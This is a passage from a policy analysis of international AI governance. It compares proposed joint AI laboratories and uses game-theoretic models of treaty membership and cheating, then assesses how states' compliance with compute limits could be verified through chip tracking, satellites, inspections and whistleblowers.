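The Collaborative's main purpose might be development, but Ho and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, using it to reward restraint. Only countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly, or to limit its military uses, could become members. But a company selling models to the Collaborative could sell the same models to a country that the members had suspended. Governments would have to forbid such sales for the suspension to have much effect.

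The Collaborative would also have to decide how powerful its models should be. A model that finds weaknesses in a country's power grid for engineers to fix could also help an attacker. Ho and colleagues propose controlling where the models' weights go and possibly excluding countries likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in January 2025, describes a European laboratory with two levels of membership. Full members would be European countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They would pay more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and have access only to non-sensitive research and to models hosted on the laboratory's computers.

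Security would follow a similar division, in which universities and companies across Europe could work on ordinary projects while the laboratory's own staff handled dangerous ones at a central site. The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to use, license the weights of riskier models to approved companies, and keep the riskiest models on its own computers. This would give it more power to withdraw access to its more dangerous models.

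The Centre for Future Generations also explains how to discipline a member, which most of the proposals do not. The laboratory could suspend the member's votes, then restrict its access to sensitive technology, and finally expel it. The offences the Centre lists are passing technology to outsiders without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. Governments would have to add training a dangerous model at home to this list before the laboratory could help to enforce a treaty.

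In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues for joint research among what they call bridge powers, countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little of either to reach the frontier alone. These countries would work together to avoid depending on the United States or China. They could join as founders or as research partners, and could contribute money, chips, data or staff. One option is to give larger contributors greater rights to use the results.

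The partnership would keep a few central sites and connect computers in several countries. It would avoid foreign-owned data centres where it could, because a foreign owner might steal data or cut off the service.

The blueprint guarantees its members access, which makes it an awkward basis for enforcing a treaty. If members could suspend a country for breaking limits on AI, access would no longer be guaranteed. A government that joined to escape pressure from the United States might not want to accept similar pressure from its partners.

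### Money, votes and suspension

The table compares the six designs on the terms that a government would probably ask about first.

| Design | Who pays | How members vote | What a suspended member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states, with no formula | Not specified | Supplies of AI chips; nothing else specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Members, in proportion to their shares | By shareholding, with extra conditions for major decisions | Use of models, AI trade, free shares and the promise about sovereignty, if it loses good standing |
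| Brundage's merged project | Governments and companies, with no formula | Left open | Not specified |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states and development programmes, with industry as a partner | Not specified | Not specified |
| European laboratory | The EU, member states and companies: €30–35 billion over three years | Partly by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | Its votes, then sensitive technology, then membership |
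| Bridge-power partnership | Members, in money, chips, data or staff | Not specified | Not specified |

Half of the designs do not specify what a suspended member would lose. That is a serious gap if the laboratory is meant to make states comply with a treaty, although most of these proposals had other main purposes, such as safety research or supporting European industry.

The voting rules matter because they affect whom the members can punish. In the European laboratory, a representative of the European Commission might break ties, but the Centre for Future Generations would give more votes to countries that invested more. Weighting votes this way makes it easier to raise money and harder to suspend the largest contributors, which are likely to have the most advanced AI industries. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote and decides by simple majority. Chatham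 House, a London research institute, argues that this prevents any one state from abusing its position. But the United States seems unlikely to pay for half a laboratory in return for one vote.

Brundage raises a different worry, that a member with its own secret project might use its votes to slow down the joint one. He suggests leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no national project to protect.

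### Staying near the frontier

How much a state loses when its access is suspended depends on how far the laboratory's models are ahead of those that companies sell. If they are six months ahead of every company's, suspension sets the state back by six months, but if they are behind, the state can buy something better the next day. A legal monopoly keeps the laboratory ahead by holding everyone else back, though it also concentrates power. Without a monopoly, the laboratory has to keep up with the companies, which could add to the race that a treaty is meant to slow.

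Keeping up would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The European laboratory's budget includes about €25 billion for data centres, enough for little more than one such cluster in 2028. Forethought's forecast is much higher. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

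The European Union plans to have five computing centres by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. If each chip were as powerful as two H100s, the five centres together would have slightly less capacity than the United States had in October 2025, according to figures that Abecassis and colleagues cite.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that progress does not depend only on money. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and some might return for an ambitious public project. Hospitals and governments might also prefer a slightly weaker model that they controlled and trusted, so losing access to it would hurt them even if a company sold a more capable one.

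That argument gives a mid-sized country a good reason to join, but it is less convincing for a state at the frontier, which already controls its own models. Chatham House expects that a public laboratory focused on safety would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for information about them. Good researchers might then prefer to work for the companies, leaving the laboratory further behind.

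Intelsat's history, as told in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), illustrates how competition can weaken a joint project. From 1964, its members invested in the project and paid to use the satellites. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent.

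Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The original agreement did not allow separate regional systems, but the one that replaced it in 1973 included a procedure for approving them. National systems began to compete in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Wealthy members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The end of the Cold War also contributed, because it had made the project less useful to the United States.

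Intelsat's lead lasted as long as it did partly because satellites and cables take years to build. An AI laboratory without a legal monopoly might lose its lead much sooner. Abecassis and colleagues report that some models whose weights anyone could download were only about three months behind the best closed models in certain abilities.

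## Why would a state join when it could stay outside?

Even a laboratory with a secure lead has to recruit member states, and a treaty without a laboratory has less to offer them. A government deciding whether to join will compare membership with staying outside while the others restrain themselves. Economists have studied this choice most closely in climate policy, where every country benefits from the others' emissions cuts.

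### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modeled what states would agree to if nobody could enforce the agreement from outside. In one model, the number of signatories, the terms and the response of non-signatories all depend on one another. In the other, the same countries face the choice repeatedly and can punish each other, but only in ways they would not later prefer to call off. In both models, when many countries share a resource, an agreement achieves little more than those countries would achieve separately.

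The Yale economist William Nordhaus calls a version of this result the "small coalition paradox". According to his *Climate Clubs* (2015), studies almost always find that climate coalitions are either small or shallow, meaning that they require little of their members.

To see why, suppose that all countries are identical and that each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country. A country's own cuts cost it half the square of their size, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone would cut 1 unit. Two countries acting together would each cut 2, because each counts the benefit to its partner, and ten would each cut 10. The table shows what happens if one member leaves and the others adjust their cuts to suit the smaller group.

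| Members | Each member's cut | What a leaver loses, because total cuts fall | What a leaver saves on its own cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 49.5 |

A group of two countries is stable, a group of three is borderline, and members of any larger group have a reason to leave. Nordhaus finds that, with the same kind of costs, ten identical countries would form five pairs. Their average carbon price, the charge for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, would be twice what they would choose separately but only a fifth of the efficient level.

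Setting up a rival agreement doesn't solve the problem. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that Barrett's result still holds with two agreements if there are many countries. That is discouraging for anyone hoping that an American bloc and a Chinese bloc could together cover the world.

### Nordhaus's climate clubs

Nordhaus argues that countries need a penalty from outside the problem. If members respond to a polluter by polluting more, they hurt themselves, much as states would if they answered a reckless AI project with reckless projects of their own. A tariff uses trade, a separate relationship, to change what the polluter stands to gain.

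The economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested the idea in a fifteen-region model of the world economy, using four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

He gives the United States as an example, assuming a carbon price of $25 a tonne and a club that already includes the other high-income countries. With no tariff, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining. Much of that gain would come from its own tariffs on countries still outside the club.

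The club worked less well when its target carbon price was higher. With a target of $25 a tonne, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation. With a target of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not persuade every region to join. At medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. Drafters of a strict AI treaty face the same danger, since a tighter limit with the same incentives could leave more of the world's AI development unregulated.

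The model assumes that outsiders never retaliate and that members profit from the tariffs they impose. Both assumptions fit AI badly. A country that stops selling chips to an outsider loses the sales, so its own companies will press it for exceptions. Members lose less by shutting an outsider out of a joint laboratory, although they forgo whatever its scientists would have contributed.

Nordhaus also assumes that members make no payments to one another, because arguments over shares can break up a coalition. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating and divide it equally, but any two of them can change the split. Two could vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could then make one of them a better offer, and the bargaining could continue indefinitely. A laboratory that gave every member the same access would leave less to argue about than one that distributed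 shares and profits.

### An example with ten states

A limit on training compute is more of a yes-or-no choice than a carbon price is, so a simpler example suits it better. In a world of ten equal states, each member gives up 5 by restraining itself, and every state, including outsiders, gains 1 from each member's restraint.

If all ten states join, each gets 10 in benefits and gives up 5, leaving it 5 better off. But joining changes a state's own payoff by 1 − 5 = −4, however many others join, so no state does.

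One possible fix is for the treaty to take effect only if all ten states ratify. Each state would then gain 5 by ratifying and nothing by refusing. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine would still gain 4 each by going ahead, so the tenth could expect them to change the rule and let it gain 9 without joining. The threat to abandon the treaty becomes believable only when the group is down to six, because if one more left, the remaining five would gain nothing by continuing. Six states might therefore stay in, gaining 1 each, while the four outsiders gained 6 each.

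If the members also run a joint laboratory, its research is worth 0.6k to each of them after they have paid for it, where k is the number of members. This value rises with k because each new member brings more scientists, data and chips. Outsiders get none of it. The table shows the choice facing the last state to join.

| Members, including this state | Its payoff inside, without research | Its payoff inside, with research | Its payoff if it had stayed out |
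|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

A state gains by joining if it would be at least the seventh member, because the research is worth 4.2 at that size, more than the loss of 4. With six members or fewer, each would do better by leaving, and the club would dissolve. With seven, no member wants to leave and the other three states want to join. The club therefore tends towards either no members or ten, with a tipping point in between.

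Drafters could get past the tipping point by requiring seven ratifications before the treaty entered into force. A state that ratified early would then bear no cost until six others had ratified. A few founders could also pay latecomers to join, or run the laboratory at a loss until it had enough members.

A penalty on outsiders could also induce states to join, as the research does. A penalty of 4 exactly cancels the loss from joining, and with anything higher, even the first state is better off joining. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and a trade ban by one country is weaker than a ban by nine. If each member's ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.6, a state is better off joining only once seven others have joined, so the penalty has a tipping point too. If every state then joins, none is penalized and each ends up with 5, compared with 11 with the laboratory.

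The laboratory can also attract a government that doubts the danger, to which a treaty alone would offer nothing. A state that sees no value in anyone's restraint loses the full 5 by joining, but the research makes up for that loss from the ninth member on.

### A leader that does not need the research

Suppose one of the ten is a leader whose own research is so good that it gains nothing from the laboratory, and that it loses 2 by sharing its methods. If all ten join, the leader gets 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. If the other nine would join only if the leader did, it should join, because it would otherwise get 0. But if they would join anyway, the leader would get 9 by staying outside, so joining would leave it 6 worse off.

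Joining lowers the leader's payoff by 6, after counting the benefit of its own restraint, and each state it brings in raises that payoff by 1. The leader therefore gains only if it brings in at least seven states. It might well have that much influence if the laboratory would be useless without the leader's chips or models. The other states have a reason to exaggerate this influence, because they each get 11 if the leader joins and 9.4 if it doesn't.

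The result also depends on how much the leader gives up. If it lost more than 8 through restraint, instead of 5, it would stay out even if the outcome depended entirely on whether it joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, and a government that expected that lead to bring military dominance would consider this a very large loss.

The example assumes that each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety, but one outsider might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that restraint is worth 10 to every state if all ten take part and nothing otherwise. The tenth state then gains 5 by joining, even without research or penalties, while a state that joins alone loses 5. Each government wants to join if it trusts all the others to join, so free-riding is no longer the main problem and inspection matters more than rewards. A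 government that believed it could build superintelligence safely and first would still prefer to stay out.

### Certification and trade bans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a penalty based on trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state would have to put the standards into law and be able to enforce them. The standards might require it to license every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

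Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified state, and could refuse to sell that state chips and other inputs. Suppose Brazil did not regulate its AI companies. A Brazilian company could not sell diagnostic software in certified countries, and a German manufacturer that built the software into its scanners could not sell the scanners there. The manufacturer would probably look for another supplier, and Brazilian companies would have a reason to ask for regulation.

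Aviation already works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can ban their airlines from operating in the United States. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also restricts trade with states that have not joined.

A few large economies could start the scheme. Trager, Kreps and Harack expect the trade rules they propose in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* to draw in other countries. Joining would require little of a small state, because the organisation could monitor its companies on its behalf. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) points out that the scheme would not need a treaty, since each country could change its own trade laws.

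In the basic version Harack describes, each certified country decides for itself whether to restrict trade with outsiders. It may prefer to leave this to others, because a country that restricts trade gives up profits while everyone shares the extra safety. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Trade with an outsider then stops by default, and the members would have to act together to let it resume.

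The strong version would be harder to launch. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key market left, others might follow until the scheme shrank back to the basic version or collapsed. The ten-state club is also vulnerable to further departures once its membership falls below the tipping point.

The penalty would hit some countries much harder than others. A country that exports no AI products would lose nothing from the import ban, though losing access to chips might hurt it. Customs officers can stop a scanner at the border more easily than software used over the internet. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could still build a dangerous system in a military laboratory. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expect military arms control to take longer.

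Trade law is another obstacle. Nordhaus thought his uniform tariff would conflict with existing treaties and wanted governments to amend them to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. An outsider has little reason to join if it expects members to back down from the restrictions.

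### MIRI's offer to outsiders

The fifteen-article treaty drafted by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would use both benefits and penalties. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer ones would pay part of their costs.

Members would ban imports of AI services from outside states and restrict sales of chips and raw materials to them. Members would also make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help with banned research anywhere in the world. If these measures failed, members could turn to sanctions or sabotage.

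This version of the access model offers members less than a joint laboratory would. They could use the clusters to run existing models and approved applications, but would get no share in frontier research because the treaty bans it. That might be enough for a country with few chips. A country that already has many would have to put them under inspection, and in return would only get access to more chips.

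MIRI also explains why the early members would bear the heaviest burden. At the start, few members share the work of monitoring many outsiders. Companies outside the agreement can undercut those inside by ignoring the safety rules, so companies in undecided countries lobby against joining. Researchers may move to wherever their work is still legal. In the ten-state example, the burden of restraint might be 7 for the first members and only 4 for the last, which makes the tipping point harder to reach. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to join early and pay for most of the monitoring, so that smaller countries can join later at less expense.

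Most governments would give up little by joining. Kenya, for example, trains no frontier models, so it would lose little by promising not to, apart from the chance to catch up later. If it could not afford the regulators and inspections that the rules required, outside help would matter more than a reward. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* similarly notes that states with inadequate regulation may lose access to powerful AI and that practical support would help them qualify. Countries with enough chips and researchers to build dangerous systems are harder cases. MIRI argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, so those two would have a great deal of influence if they agreed.

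### Why states at the frontier might join

The main objection to using access as an incentive is that the states whose restraint matters most are those at the frontier, and they have the least need for access. Clare and colleagues add that leading states may not want to share strategically important systems.

A leading state might join to secure other states' restraint, offering its research in exchange. On paper, this trade is worthwhile if the leader's entry changes what the others do. It is most plausible when the leader fears a particular rival, though the two states might not be able to agree on terms.

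Leading AI states might also join to keep their foreign customers. Trager and colleagues argue that if most large markets required certification, any country with a commercial AI industry would strongly want it. American companies sell AI worldwide, and a ban covering Europe, Japan and India would be expensive for them. But the United States also has a huge domestic market and could retaliate against countries that shut out its products. The threat of a ban would be more effective against a middle-sized exporter such as South Korea or Canada.

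The states leading in AI also depend on foreign suppliers. They need Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and high-bandwidth memory, which MIRI notes comes mostly from two South Korean companies and one American one. In principle, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could refuse to supply a leading state that stayed outside. They have already helped to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Taiwan and South Korea seem much less likely to do the same to the United States, which they rely on for their defence.

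These replies are stronger if the leading state already thinks uncontrolled AI is dangerous. Scher and colleagues found the political will missing in 2025, and they reported that it was still missing in the version of their paper published in July 2026. In the ten-state example, a leading state that sees no value in restraint loses 5 by holding back and 2 by sharing its research, and gains nothing even if every other state joins. Only a penalty above 7 would change its decision, and the countries that could impose one include its allies.

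## What would stop a member from cheating?

A state that joins an agreement may still do better by cheating. It can secretly train a model above the limit while benefiting from the other members' restraint and keeping its place in any joint laboratory. A self-interested member will comply only if p × L > G, where p is the chance that others catch it cheating, L is what it would then lose and G is what it would gain by cheating.

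### When compliance pays

Suppose a member would gain 8 from a secret training run, the others have a 0.4 chance of discovering it, and the treaty's penalty is 10. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 8, so the member expects to gain by cheating. The members could remove that incentive by raising the penalty above 20 or the chance of detection above 0.8.

Now suppose the members also run a joint laboratory whose research is worth 2 a year to each of them for the next ten years. Benefits that arrive later count for less, so at a discount rate of 10 per cent those ten years are worth about 12.3 today. A member that paid the penalty and also lost access to the laboratory would lose 22.3. The expected loss from cheating is now 0.4 × 22.3 = 8.9, which is slightly more than the gain.

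The answer changes again if the member has already absorbed half the value of the research, perhaps by copying the laboratory's model weights and training methods. It would then lose only 6.1 from suspension. Its expected loss falls to 0.4 × 16.1 = 6.5, which is less than it would gain by cheating. A laboratory that keeps supplying new results or computing time can discipline its members by threatening to withhold them, but it can't use what it has already handed over as leverage.

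A fixed end date causes a similar problem. After three years of a ten-year programme, the remaining seven are worth about 9.7, which brings the expected loss down to 7.9, just below the gain from cheating. Members would therefore have to extend the programme long before it was due to finish. Short suspensions are also weak, because a member suspended for two years would lose access worth only 3.5, and the expected loss would be 5.4.

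The example so far assumes that a cheating member keeps its gain of 8 even when caught. If inspectors found the training run early enough to stop it, the member would lose that gain too. Under the treaty alone, its expected loss would then rise from 4 to 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, so early detection would deter cheating almost as much as doubling the penalty.

### False accusations

Members will sometimes punish a state that has done nothing wrong. If an honest member faces a chance q of this, only the difference between p and q deters cheating, so the condition becomes (p − q) × L > G. In the laboratory example, a false-accusation rate of just over 4 per cent is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

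Members could compensate with a heavier penalty, but that would deter honest states from joining. Suppose there is no laboratory and q is 0.1. The penalty would have to exceed 26.7, and an honest member would expect to lose about 2.7 from being penalized by mistake. A state that otherwise expected to gain 2 from membership would stay out. If better inspections raised the chance of catching a real cheat to 0.8, a penalty of 11.5 would be enough. The honest state would then expect to lose only 1.15, so it would join.

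*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how often inspectors relying on power use would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100s. If a method wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, inspectors would have 100 to 300 innocent sites to visit.

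### When no penalty is large enough

If cheating is worth more to a member than everything the others can take away, even certain detection will not deter it. In the laboratory example, a state that expected to gain 30 would cheat even if it knew the others would find out. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance might value it at far more than 30, and might also expect to become strong enough to ignore the penalty.

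The other members would have to stop such a state's project before it succeeded, by cutting off its supplies or, in MIRI's draft, by sabotage or force. How long they have depends on how many chips the state has hidden. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in 28 hours but would need 19 months to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A thousand would need 16 years. Better algorithms would shorten these times, as would starting from a model copied from the joint laboratory.

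### Methods of detection and their readiness

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks. The table lists the main alternatives to self-reporting. Its readiness ratings draw on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND.

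| Method | What inspectors can learn | What they would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Chips nobody registered | Possible within a year or so |
| Location signals | Roughly where a working chip is | Chips in transit or switched off | Early versions in use |
| Cloud providers' records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Privately owned data centres | Providers already keep them for billing |
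| Satellites and energy monitoring | Where large data centres are | Small or disguised ones | Ready for large sites |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Older chips without meters | Years away |
| Network taps and sensors | What a declared cluster is running | Undeclared clusters | In development |
| On-site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and working | Sites they don't know about | Ready |
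| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, plans and research | Small, loyal teams | Ready, but with uncertain results |

### Keeping track of chips

A registry shows only where chips are supposed to be, so someone has to check where they actually are. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about American export controls, suggest that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A chip smuggled to another country would probably arrive late or not at all. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one American study, so an occasional request would not disrupt them much. An international agreement would need inspection offices that every member trusted.

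Location signals would allow more frequent checks. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A cheating member could delay the reply to hide a chip's location, use fast private cables to make the chip seem closer to a server than it is, or take over one of the servers.

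The United States is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would make chipmakers track exported AI chips and report suspected smuggling. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the US semiconductor trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but that congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could meet them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 3 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

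Nvidia announced that week that it would make some foreign cloud providers use its own tracking tool (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*), or about one in 200 of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Because the tool reports to an American company that is helping to enforce American law, China would hardly accept it as a neutral check on Chinese data centres, or as proof that the United States was keeping its promises.

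A chip's location does not show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which is why Congress is also considering a bill to regulate remote access. Cloud providers can help because they already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power. Software trained on similar data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody tried to deceive the software in that test, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports no systematic test against customers who disguise their work. A customer could also divide a training run between several providers so that none of them would see the whole run.

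### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites are good at finding very large data centres. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones.

Cooling equipment is much of the reason large data centres are easier to spot than small ones. A building with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of its size. A building with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a government can keep them out of its airspace. Checking electricity records requires the local utility's cooperation, and millions of other businesses each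 use about as much power as a small data centre.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. If a member conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. They estimate that roughly a million existing chips may have no traceable owner. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could match Grok 4's training computation in about two months, so hidden sites may be the most serious gap in the system. Tracking new chips would stop the gap from growing but would not find the chips already missing.

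Inspecting declared sites more thoroughly would not reveal cheating at secret ones either. The International Atomic Energy Agency once concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar problem for AI, in which a cheating member could develop better algorithms in a small secret data centre and then use them to train models there.

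### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they still have to find out what it is computing. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and an owner might be able to alter the readings through the chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a secure meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, the meters would be in general use between 2032 and 2034.

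Inspectors could add network taps to existing clusters sooner. These devices copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with what the owner has declared. Power sensors could provide a separate check, since a cluster that uses much more electricity than its declared work requires is probably doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these devices, and those inside chips, until researchers develop them much further.

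Trust is a particular difficulty because China may suspect an American monitoring device of stealing secrets, and the United States may suspect a Chinese one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other tools to tell from the records whether the owner had followed the rules. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* explains that developers are still building many of those tools, including a way to prove that a computer's memory has been erased.

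In November 2026, American, Chinese and European researchers set out possible verification methods for the United States and China in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two governments could agree on a practical arrangement. It is encouraging that researchers from both countries wrote the paper together, but neither government has adopted its proposals.

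### Inspections and informants

Inspectors can visit data centres without any new technology, but a determined cheat can fool them. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors fake servers with copied labels and serial numbers after shipping the real ones. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present and testing that the machines work. They also consider video inspections, which would be cheaper but easier to fake, since a cheat might use AI to generate footage of a data centre that followed the rules.

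People who work on a secret project may know things that no sensor can detect, such as where a hidden site is and what it is for. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to being ready, but the success of these methods depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government might also threaten informants or their families.

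Very few people may be able to lead such a project. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of 150 people, but a project that needed only a few of them would have few potential whistleblowers.

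### Combining the methods

None of these methods has to work every time. If four independent methods each had a 0.4 chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be 0.87. The original penalty of 10 would then be enough to deter cheating, even without a laboratory.

Combining methods also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each method had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest state, the four together would do so about 19 per cent of the time. The difference between p and q would then be 0.68, and the penalty of 10 would no longer be enough. Members should therefore use the cheaper methods to decide where to send inspectors, and punish a state only on stronger evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar sequence for exported chips, with location signals as a continuous check and visits or video inspections when something looks wrong.

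The methods may also be less independent than this calculation assumes. A government that hid a data centre inside a military base could defeat satellites, inspectors and whistleblowers at the same time.

### What a joint laboratory's staff might notice

A joint laboratory would need the same checks, because its managers could see only what members did inside it. A member could send some of its scientists to the laboratory and put others to work on a secret project that used what the first group learned.

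Scientists working side by side might still notice things that inspectors missed. If the laboratory employed many of the people capable of leading a frontier project, it would be suspicious for a country to suddenly call several of them home without explanation. Scientists might also ask questions that made sense only if they had already trained a larger model. But the same staff could tell their own government which signs the others were looking for. All this is speculative, since no such laboratory exists. The more strictly a laboratory separated its teams to protect secrets, as MAGIC would, the less colleagues would learn about one another.

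Letting outsiders work inside national laboratories could provide some of the same information. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees during a model's training. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but current rules give outside evaluators no lasting role inside a laboratory. The Chinese government might find it easier to send scientists to a shared site abroad than to admit foreigners to its own companies.

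### Who decides on punishment, and how quickly

Much of the research on verification stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave open how members should respond once they detect cheating. A slow or uncertain response lowers a cheater's expected loss, just as poor detection does, because that loss depends on the chance of being punished as well as the chance of being caught.

Under the MIRI treaty, the council could take nearly a week to decide, and the United States and China could each veto a collective penalty against itself. The only quick alternative is for another member to act alone. The pauses that Scholefield and colleagues propose could work well against a company, but a national institute is unlikely to stop a secret project run by its own government.

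The managers of a joint laboratory could suspend a member's access within minutes, much as cloud companies already do with customers who break their rules. The founding agreement would have to let the managers do this without a vote, because otherwise a powerful member might be able to block it.

A temporary suspension also does less harm if the accusation is false. In the example, a member wrongly suspended for two months would lose about 0.3, compared with 10 under the treaty's penalty. Members could therefore suspend access on fairly weak evidence while inspectors investigated, and save sanctions for proven violations. They would need safeguards against abuse, because a government that expected to lose access whenever it quarrelled with another member would not value it highly.

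Governments may eventually be able to enforce their decisions through AI chips. In one design, a chip would need a renewable licence and would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the licence ran out. This penalty would take effect quickly and reach a violator's own data centres, unlike suspension from a laboratory. Foster plans to propose a licensing requirement for advanced chips in 2027, according to Infobae. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject chip licensing if it gives one country the power to disable another's chips. Requiring several governments to agree would make the system more acceptable but slower.

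Once a violator has lost its access, the other members need to give it a reason to stop. They can let it return if it closes its secret project and admits inspectors, so that it still has years of the laboratory's research to gain. If they expel it permanently, it gains nothing from the laboratory by stopping and may as well finish the model.

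## When would a leading state share research, and when would its rival accept?

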